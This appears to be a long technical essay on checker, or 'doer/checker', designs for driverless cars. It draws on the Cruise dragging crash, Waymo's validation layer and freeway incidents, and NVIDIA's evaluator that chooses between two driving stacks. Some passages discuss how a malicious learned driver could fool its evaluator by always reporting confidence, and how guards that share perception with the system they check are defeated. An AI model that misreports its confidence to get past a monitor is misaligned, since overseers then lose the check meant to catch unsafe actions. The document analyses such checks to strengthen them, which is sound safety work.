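On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and braked to a stop. It then pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safe. She was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 6 metres, injuring her further. She survived with severe injuries.

The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both and advised readers to assume they show Cruise in the best possible light.

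These documents describe Cruise's software as having monitors that detect malfunctions and a subsystem that chooses a response after a collision. They do not mention an independent, high-integrity checker that can reject the driving software's trajectories, so they do not describe a strict doer/checker design. The crash is therefore evidence about the safe action, but not about how well a checker detects unsafe driving.

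### From the green light to the final stop

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then began to cross there against her signal.

| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed (km/h) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the software predicts that she will be out of the way in time |
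| −5.3 | 22 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 24 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | 28 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | 30 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 31 | The software has lost track of her but detects something on the road, and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 30 | The front bumper hits her; the software records a side impact |
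| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It begins to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest |

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent thinks the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But it also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her would have prevented any contact. That moment was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, so a car that braked for a crash in the next lane could probably have stopped in time. Koopman also objects that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane.

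What followed is less open to dispute. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### Why the car moved again

The collision detection subsystem chose the response, using information from perception and the map:

1. It registered the contact and classified what the car had hit. Cruise's software treated anything other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person, so it made no difference that perception had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian.
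2. It estimated where the contact had occurred from the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The subsystem concluded that she was beside the car and not in front of it.
3. It rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore chose an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over to the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop.
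4. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have satisfied this command by staying where it was. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the car set off to find a better place.

The car would probably have stayed still if the subsystem had located her correctly or if the map had been right. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The software selected the wrong action because its information about the situation was wrong.

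A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. A malfunction monitor ended the dragging. Her body held back the car, so its wheels turned at different rates, and the monitor treated the mismatch as a fault and triggered a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

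That monitor was much simpler than the perception software and had no information about people. It supports the case for simple checks, but only weakly, because it was built for another purpose and took four seconds to react. The car then needed three more seconds to stop.

### The minimal risk condition

The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the safe state that an automated vehicle is expected to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman summarises it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

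Koopman warns that the name "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the remaining risk does not have to be the lowest available. SAE J3016, which defines the term, states that safety is outside its scope. The definition also concerns only crashes, so a car that blocks an ambulance can still satisfy it.

Cruise had several ways of reaching this condition after a malfunction. Exponent reproduces a scale that Cruise published in 2022, in which the response depends on how well the car can still drive:

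| Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor fault, full driving ability | Work until the end of the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to the depot |
| Reduced driving ability | Pull over at a safe place by the roadside |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, steering clear of places such as junctions |
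| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in lane |

Pulling over is the preferred stop on this scale, and stopping in lane is the last resort, much like the motion stop in Carnegie Mellon's design. This order makes sense for a malfunction because stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. The car can also choose between these responses largely from its own diagnostics.

After a collision, the right response depends on what is outside the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software based its response on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over to reduce the danger and the disruption to traffic, and in others it stayed where it was.

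Smart Cities Dive reports that complaints about stranded Cruise cars began almost as soon as the service started in summer 2022. Koopman suggests that such public criticism could have led designers to let the car move after a collision without waiting for help, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### What the car needed to know

The software could identify pulling over as dangerous only if it detected that a person was underneath the car. Koopman proposes that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under it, is unambiguous. That condition was hard to meet after the crash, because the lidar worked poorly close to the car's body and the impact had disrupted tracking.

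Checking the pull-over path might not have helped, because a gate like those in Carnegie Mellon's design would have approved the path if the map showed nobody under the car.

Whether an action is safe therefore depends on the situation. A car with no driver to deal with the consequences has to choose between actions that are each dangerous in some circumstances. To choose well, it needs some of the understanding of its surroundings that the checker was supposed to work without.

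Sometimes a crude rule is enough. For example, a rule could require the car to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person, until a human had assessed the scene. Applying it would take only two facts, that contact had occurred and that the object was not a vehicle, and Cruise's software had both. The rule would not depend on where the woman was or which lane the car was in.

Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. One assistant saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for this kind of remote assistance, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting could have avoided the dragging.

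A remote assistant can still misjudge the scene. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise first classified the crash as minor because its remote assistance team had described it as a "minor collision". The rule works best if the car stays still by default and the assistant needs a positive reason to move it.

The drawback is that a car will sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump. Such stops should be rare. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, five of which involved a collision.

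### The recall

Cruise recalled the collision detection subsystem in all 950 copies of its driverless software in November 2023. By then it had paused its driverless fleet, and California had suspended Cruise's permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

Cruise spent three weeks running simulations and reviewing old driving data, and estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 10 mph in city traffic, that is once every 1 million to 10 million hours, or 100 to 1,000 times the target rate used earlier, one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ hours. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so ordinary road testing could easily have missed the flaw.

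The remedy was a software update that, Cruise reported, would have kept the car still on October 2. But the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle, as Uber's engineers did when they replayed the Tempe crash. The recall report does not explain how the update changed the subsystem's decisions. It may have made the subsystem better at locating people, or it may only have made the car less likely to move.

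Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting service. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating and none of its driving software was in use on public roads. The update therefore has no long record in driverless service from which to judge how well it worked.

### When standing still is the hazard

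Stopping to ask a human is the obvious alternative to moving, as the Cruise car did in 2023, but it can cause problems when many cars do it at once. Hundreds did so during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

A fire at an electrical substation knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation that requests backed up, and cars stood in traffic while they waited.

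*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's figures. The company had 829 cars in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, but up to 64 stops ended only when someone came to move the car.

Three of the stopped cars directly affected the fire department:

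- Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that more crews could get through.
- An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped car was in its way.
- Another car blocked a crew on its way to a second fire, while a dispatcher waited on hold with Waymo.

SFMTA acknowledges that its records were not designed to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect is hard to separate from the power cut's. It believes staff recorded too few incidents because they were busy with the emergency. Waymo could resolve part of the uncertainty, but its representatives declined to disclose how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic when they appeared at a city hearing in March 2026, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

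Waiting for a human is a good response to a collision because collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, but a power cut affects the whole fleet at the same time. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. If a tenth of those cars needed help at once, each operator would have more than four cars to help, even with all 70 on duty.

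The event that stops the cars can also cut them off from help. The power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake or flood could leave hundreds of cars stranded in front of emergency vehicles. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. An engineer who assesses the safe action for one car at a time would miss this problem.

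Driverless cars continued to cause obstructions in 2026, even without a citywide power cut. On March 1 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In June EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that Texas would require operators to have licences and emergency response plans. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that in July NHTSA identified a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from manufacturers.

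California will fine companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Designers trying to avoid these fines might make cars too ready to move, as Cruise's was. But a remote assistant needs far less than 30 minutes to look at the cameras after a collision, so a company can have its cars wait for that check and still comply.

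### Enlarging the set of safe actions

Stopping manoeuvres remain far easier to assure than driving in general. Cruise's pull-over lasted seven seconds, covered 6 metres and never exceeded 12 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in little more than a metre, so it needs to sense only a small area around it. It doesn't have to merge, overtake or reach a destination. Engineers can test such a manoeuvre much more thoroughly than a whole journey, provided that a separate rule covers people who may already be under or against the car.

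Designers can also give the car more actions to choose from. The cases so far suggest at least these:

| Situation | Suitable action | What the car has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial malfunction in moving traffic | Pull over | Its own remaining abilities; free space at the roadside |
| Collision with a possible person | Stay still until a human has assessed the scene | That contact occurred; that the object was not a vehicle |
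| Traffic lights out across a district | Treat each junction as a four-way stop | That the lights have failed; which cars arrived first |
| Emergency vehicle behind a stopped car | Move aside slowly | Where the emergency vehicle needs to go; that nobody is under or beside the car |

Each new action makes it more likely that the car has a suitable one, but it also adds a decision. A contact sensor and a coarse classification are enough for the second row, whereas the last row requires perception that is much harder to assure. If two rows apply at once, as when an ambulance arrives for someone trapped under the car, the software also needs a rule for which takes priority. In this example the car should stay still. Responders who reached the Cruise car asked the remote assistants not to move it.

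Some improvements can be made without adding to the onboard software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safe failure as one followed by a recovery process, as when a train halts after a fault and is then taken out of service. Railway signals can keep other trains away in the meantime, but a city street has no such protection, so the harm a stopped car causes depends heavily on how quickly someone moves it.

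In San Francisco, firefighters first try to direct a stopped robotaxi with hand signals, then contact the company through the car's speaker. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release control so a firefighter can drive it away. On the day of the power cut, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency line, mostly on hold. A California law gave operators until July 1, 2026 to provide a line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. Having enough staff to answer that line would make stopping safer without adding code to the checker.

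## Waymo and NVIDIA: checkers for learned drivers on the road today

Unlike Cruise, Waymo has publicly described an independent checker for its driving software. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo has replaced many specialised programs, such as one for tracking cars and another for reading traffic lights, with a few large neural networks. It chose not to use a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, because engineers would struggle to work out why such a network made a decision. It also added what it calls an independent onboard validation layer.

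The layer tests every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". This is a doer/checker design, and its tests cover more than those of Carnegie Mellon's gates, which could approve a path through a red light.

### How much of Waymo's checker is learned?

Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo has not explained what the learned parts do, so it is unclear whether they weaken the checker.

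A learned judge might only add rejections to those made by fixed rules. Suppose both examine each trajectory, and the car follows it only if both accept. If the fixed rules miss 10% of unsafe trajectories and the learned judge misses 20%, together they miss at most 10%. Engineers could build the fixed rules to high integrity without relying on the learned judge to catch anything more. This arrangement causes more false alarms, because either checker can reject a safe trajectory.

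The learned parts might instead supply facts that the rules need, such as whether a light is red or where a cyclist is heading. The rules would then be only as reliable as the network that supplies those facts. Checking that the car obeys traffic law almost certainly requires some learned input of this kind, since the car has to recognise signs, signals and lane markings before it can apply the law.

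Waymo has published only a few sentences about the layer. It gives no integrity rating, miss rate or false-alarm rate, and does not explain what the car does after a rejection or whether the layer has its own perception. If the layer uses the doer's perception, it is "independent" only in that separate software judges the trajectory, and it shares the doer's blind spots, as Carnegie Mellon's gates do.

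The same post describes the Waymo Critic, a program that reviews driving on the road and in simulation and flags anything from a broken traffic law to uncomfortable braking. It helps engineers improve the doer, so it is not the checker. But if Waymo trains the doer on tests that resemble the validation layer's own, the remaining failures may be mostly ones the layer can't detect, which is the risk Terrosi and colleagues raised.

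### NVIDIA's second driver

NVIDIA pairs its learned driving system with a complete second one. It chose the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an ordinary passenger car, to debut its DRIVE AV software, and planned to bring the system to US roads during 2026.

NVIDIA describes the CLA's driving function as enhanced level 2 driver assistance, which means that a person has to supervise it throughout. Mercedes chief Ola Källenius called it "a very sophisticated level two system", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). NVIDIA also uses the label "Level 2++", which is not one of SAE's levels. It offers the same platform for level 4, where nobody supervises, but the CLA's performance with a driver watching is poor evidence of how the platform would perform without one.

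NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the design in a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. The doer is Alpamayo, a neural network that NVIDIA trained end to end, from camera images to steering, braking and acceleration. It also outputs an explanation of what it is about to do. Huang acknowledged that nobody could know such a network was perfectly safe without driving it forever.

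NVIDIA therefore runs a "classical" stack in parallel, with its own perception and planning, designed so that engineers can trace how it works. A "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between this stack and Alpamayo. Alpamayo drives if the evaluator is confident that it can handle the situation safely. Otherwise, the classical stack drives.

This closely resembles Simplex, with the evaluator as the decision logic and the classical stack as the trusted controller. It also gives the car a better safe action than braking, because the classical stack can keep driving. But the classical stack is not simple, since it can drive a car through a city, and Huang said it took six or seven years to build. The evaluator might be small, but NVIDIA has published too little about it to tell.

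Accounts of how the car chooses also differ. Huang described a judgement about confidence. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports NVIDIA vice-president Sarah Tariq's explanation that the car takes the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, an article by the software supplier Spyrosoft, describes a mathematically defined override called the Safety Force Field that sits above both stacks.

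How well the design does on the malicious-doer test depends on how the evaluator judges Alpamayo's path. If the evaluator relies on Alpamayo's own confidence or explanation, a malicious Alpamayo would always report that it was confident, and the design would be a command override. If the evaluator compares the path with the obstacles the classical stack has found, a malicious Alpamayo could hit only what the classical stack had missed. Weighing comfort against safety would be another mistake, because the evaluator could then choose a smooth path over a safer one.

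An override above both stacks could also catch the classical stack's mistakes. But Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the Safety Force Field, like RSS, for relying on the same picture of the surroundings as the system it checks.

### What the safety certificates cover

In the same speech, Huang claimed that every line of code in the system was "safety certified". NVIDIA also calls the classical stack's perception and planning safety-certified, without specifying an ASIL. The news aggregator Particle News reports an ASIL D rating for the underlying operating system, DriveOS 6.0, but gives no rating for either driving stack.

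A highly rated operating system can keep a fault in one program from corrupting another, a protection that a doer and checker need if they share a computer. Huang said the car has two of NVIDIA's Orin processors, although RoboHorizon reports only one. With two, one chip could fail without disabling both stacks. But none of this shows that the classical stack plans safe paths or that the evaluator switches to it in time.

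Certifying every line of code would not cover Alpamayo's behaviour either. The version that NVIDIA released to researchers has 10 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it drives. Even if the code that multiplies these numbers is flawless, the network can misread a junction. Another Spyrosoft article, *NVIDIA Alpamayo and the AI case for L4 autonomy*, similarly tells carmakers that buying a certified platform does not resolve the conflict between ISO 26262 and a network of this size.

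In the CLA, the person at the wheel is still the last checker and can brake if both stacks get something wrong. Källenius said he drove for more than an hour through fairly heavy traffic without interruption. Long trouble-free drives like that encourage the automation complacency that the NTSB described after the Uber crash.

### Guards with and without AI

Bloomfield and Rushby classify guards, their word for checkers, by whether they use AI. An assured guard uses no AI to perceive its surroundings or choose its response, so engineers can verify all of it by conventional methods. Their example is a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, however the AI behaves.

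A guard that depends on AI, even only for perception, is unassured. An RSS checker that gets its list of road users from a neural network is therefore unassured, even if engineers have proved its rules correct. Unassured guards can still prevent many accidents, but they lack a justified limit on how often they fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby set out eight ways of combining AI, guards and backups. Five of them help to place Waymo and NVIDIA:

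| Arrangement | Assured? | Does it match either company? |
|---|---|---|
| AI driver with a conventional backup guard | Yes, for the hazards the backup covers | NVIDIA, if its classical stack uses no AI |
| Guard that shares the AI driver's perception | No | Waymo, if its layer has no perception of its own |
| Guard with its own, different AI perception | No | Waymo, if its layer has its own perception; NVIDIA, if its classical stack uses neural networks to perceive |
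| Guard that shares the AI driver's perception, plus a conventional backup | Yes, through the backup | Neither company describes such a backup |
| Guard that uses a picture combined from two AI perception systems, plus a conventional backup | Yes, through the backup | Neither company describes such a backup |

The word "classical" is not enough to determine which row NVIDIA belongs in. The trade publication TechInformed calls the second stack rules-based, but a planner can follow written rules and still get its list of obstacles from a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby think that software without machine learning can build only a crude picture of a road scene. A stack that can take over in city traffic needs a much better picture, so it very likely uses learned perception, which would make it an unassured guard.

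Two different perception systems are usually better than one, but nobody can establish how much better, because some scenes are hard for both, as some inputs are for any two complex channels. Bloomfield and Rushby give the Cruise crash as an example and doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They also warn that however many such cases developers collect, there will be more.

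### Layers that end in a conventional backup

Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is the layered design mentioned earlier, which puts an assured guard underneath the unassured ones. They take the idea from nuclear power stations, which often have three layers of control:

1. The operating system runs the plant efficiently.
2. A limitation system steps in if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and keeps it running.
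3. A shutdown system stops the reactor if the plant leaves that range.

Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

In a car, the AI driver would take the first role, an AI-based checker such as Waymo's the second, and a conventional emergency brake the third. Suppose the driver produces one unsafe trajectory per 100 hours and the AI-based checker catches 99% of them. The emergency brake then acts once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 100. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, this reduces hard stops from 100 a day to one. Nobody has to prove the 99%, because a lower figure would cause more hard stops but would not by itself keep the brake from working.

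For the middle layer, Bloomfield and Rushby are attracted to a form of perception modelled on theories of the human brain. Most perception software starts from the sensor data and works out which objects caused it. Theirs would start from the current picture of the road, predict what the sensors should detect next, and treat a large error as a surprise that calls for slower reasoning. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, for example, the software might infer that something undetected is blocking the view, such as a white lorry against clouds, and slow down or change lanes. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest confidence in such a system, which is all the middle layer needs.

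Bloomfield and Rushby note that US rules will require automatic emergency braking, the bottom layer, on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. Some of these systems use machine learning, so not all of them would count as assured. A developer also has to make the emergency brake work alongside the AI driver, as Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo system showed.

A more serious limit is that the backup covers only what it can recognise. A conventional braking system can detect a solid object straight ahead, but not that a lane is closed, a school bus has its stop arm out or a police officer is holding back traffic. If only AI can recognise these situations, the AI has no assured backup for them, and adding more AI-based layers doesn't provide one.

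Developers can sometimes avoid this by changing what the vehicle has to do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI perception. Keeping robotaxis off freeways is similar. Checking that the planned route contains no freeway requires only the car's position and a map, which engineers can verify far more easily than a program that recognises roadworks.

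### Can a car drive better than its rules?

Practitioners also object that a system checked by simple rules performs only as well as those rules. If the rules can't tell a paper bag from a rock, the checker will brake for both, even when the doer can tell them apart. On this view, a simple checker reduces an expensive learned driver to the level of the crude software it replaced.

This is true only where the rules forbid something. A checker forbids some actions and leaves the doer free to choose among the rest. A doer that slows down beside parked vans will still do so even if the checker has no rule about them. The car as a whole can therefore be far safer than its rules require. But the objection is right about what a developer can guarantee. If the doer is rated QM, the developer can't use its good driving as evidence in the safety argument and can claim only what the rules enforce.

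The problem is more serious in NVIDIA's design, because its checker hands the driving over to the classical stack instead of rejecting a single action. Huang presented Alpamayo's reasoning as the way to handle rare situations that no developer could list in advance. But the checker hands over when it is not confident, which is probably most common in rare situations. The car may then drive only as well as the older classical stack in the situations where Alpamayo was supposed to help most.

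The classical stack is worth having only if the evaluator can predict when Alpamayo will fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations, of which Alpamayo would mishandle 20 and the classical stack 50. If the evaluator hands over all 1,000, the car mishandles 50 instead of the 20 it would have mishandled with Alpamayo alone. If the evaluator hands over only 100, including 18 of Alpamayo's 20 failures, and the classical stack mishandles 10 of them, the car mishandles 12 in total, because Alpamayo still mishandles the two that weren't handed over.

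Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) reply to the objection in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They agree that simple physical rules are not enough. A filter that prevents a robot arm from hitting people can't recognise that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. A language model might recognise it, but can't react fast enough to prevent a collision. They conclude that a robot needs several different checks outside the learned model, each suited to a different kind of failure.

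In their design, a monitoring layer estimates risk from the robot's perception, planning and control. A decision gate screens each plan and triggers replanning if the plan is inappropriate. An action gate then enforces physical limits on the commands, and the learned model must not be able to bypass it. Waymo's combination of traffic laws and physical limits partly overlaps with this design, with the laws closer to the decision gate and the physical limits closer to the action gate.

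Kim and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, also reject training the model to be safe as a substitute for external checks. Training improves the model's usual behaviour, but without those checks, nothing stops a bad decision from reaching the motors when the model meets a hazard it has never seen.

Their reply answers only part of the objection. More capable checks catch more kinds of mistake and let the robot do more than simple rules would allow. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that checks based on language models can hallucinate, that attackers can manipulate them, and that methods for screening decisions get much worse in unfamiliar conditions. The decision gate therefore shares some of the doer's weaknesses, and the action gate, with its simple rules, is still the only part likely to meet a high integrity rating.

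### What 270 million miles can show

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

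The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That is roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a difference far too large to be chance.

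These figures are strong evidence that the whole car is safer than a typical human driver on the roads where Waymo operates, but they are very little evidence of how well the checker works. Suppose a car has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Its doer might fail once in 100 hours, with a checker that misses one failure in 1,000, or once in 50,000 hours, with a checker that misses half. The road record would be the same, but in the second case most of the safety would come from the doer, even though the checker was supposed to remove the need to trust it.

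The mileage is also too small to show how often the rarest accidents happen. Even at an average of 10 mph, 270 million miles is 27 million hours. If Waymo's cars had driven that long without a catastrophic failure, engineers could be 95% confident only that the rate was below one in 9 million hours, which is about 110 times the earlier target of one in 10⁹ hours.

Those miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. The problem is worse for a checker because its miss rate can change whenever the developer retrains the doer.

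A good record in one place also may not carry over to another. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) breaks the insurance institute's result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. Differences in traffic or in the human drivers could explain this variation, but it is a reason not to assume that a record from city streets also holds for freeways.

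### Into the construction zone

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, and its cars had problems with roadworks within months. Quartz (2026) reports that cars in Phoenix responded wrongly to construction closures once on April 11 and five more times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove past traffic cones and through lanes where people were working. Waymo paused its freeway rides, filed a recall, and began restoring them in late July.

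On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the traffic behind them. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

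Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not appear in the company's crash figures, even though driving at speed among road workers is dangerous.

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but the cars in a fleet all run the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. This is probably why seven cars made the same mistake on one day. A checker can't prevent these repeated mistakes if it has the same gap in every car.

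Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA describe three kinds of fault, which would place different demands on a checker:

| Fault | What the car did | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| School buses (December 2025) | Stopped for a bus or began to stop, then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | A rule to wait for both signals to end, and perception that can read them |
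| Flooded roads (May 2026) | Detected a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross, but on faster roads sometimes only slowed down | A rule to stop before the water |
| Freeway roadworks (July 2026) | Entered construction zones and drove through them at speed | Recognition of the closure, and a rule for what to do when another hazard conflicts with it |

The school-bus fault, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), broke a rule that a checker could enforce with one line of logic. The checker would need perception to track the bus's lights and stop arm for as long as the bus was there.

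To catch the flooded-road fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a checker would have to judge the depth of the water or accept many false alarms. The fault looks easier to catch because the car had already detected the water and, as with Cruise, the mistake lay in its response. But the report covers only lanes that might be impassable, and stopping for every large puddle on a fast road would invite rear-end collisions.

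Roadworks are the hardest of the three. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes: the car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first is a perception failure, which a checker that relies on the doer's perception would share. The second is a conflict between rules. A car that finds its lane closed may have to brake hard in fast traffic, squeeze into the next lane or drive past the cones. A checker that tests only for collisions could rank driving past the cones best, because the closed lane is often the emptiest space on the road.

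Waymo has not said when it introduced the validation layer, so the earlier faults may predate it. The November incidents came about ten weeks after Waymo said the layer checked every trajectory against traffic law. If the layer worked as described, it either had no effective test for these situations, failed to detect them, or rated the alternatives as worse. Any of these would be a miss by the checker or a gap in its definition of "unsafe", and the outside evidence can't show which.

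### Evidence that would test the checker

Developers could answer such questions by publishing what their checkers do between crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, measurements that show when an assumption behind a safety argument is failing. If the argument assumes a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians, engineers would count how often it comes closer, even when nobody is hurt. Many violations by a single car may mean it has a dirty sensor, while too many across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or the safety argument. UL 4600 has extensive requirements for these indicators.

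Entries into closed lanes would make a good indicator because they are far more common than the serious crashes they might cause. The checker's log would be even more useful, since it could show how often the checker rejects a trajectory, how many rejections were justified, and how many accepted trajectories engineers later found to be unsafe. For NVIDIA, the equivalent figures are how often the evaluator hands over to the classical stack and how often that stack then makes a mistake.

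California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. More miles without an incident would be weak evidence, because cars rarely encounter freeway closures. Waymo could instead replay recorded closures in simulation and give the validation layer trajectories that lead past the cones. If the layer rejected them even when the driving software had failed to recognise the closure, that would be direct evidence that the checker works independently of the doer.
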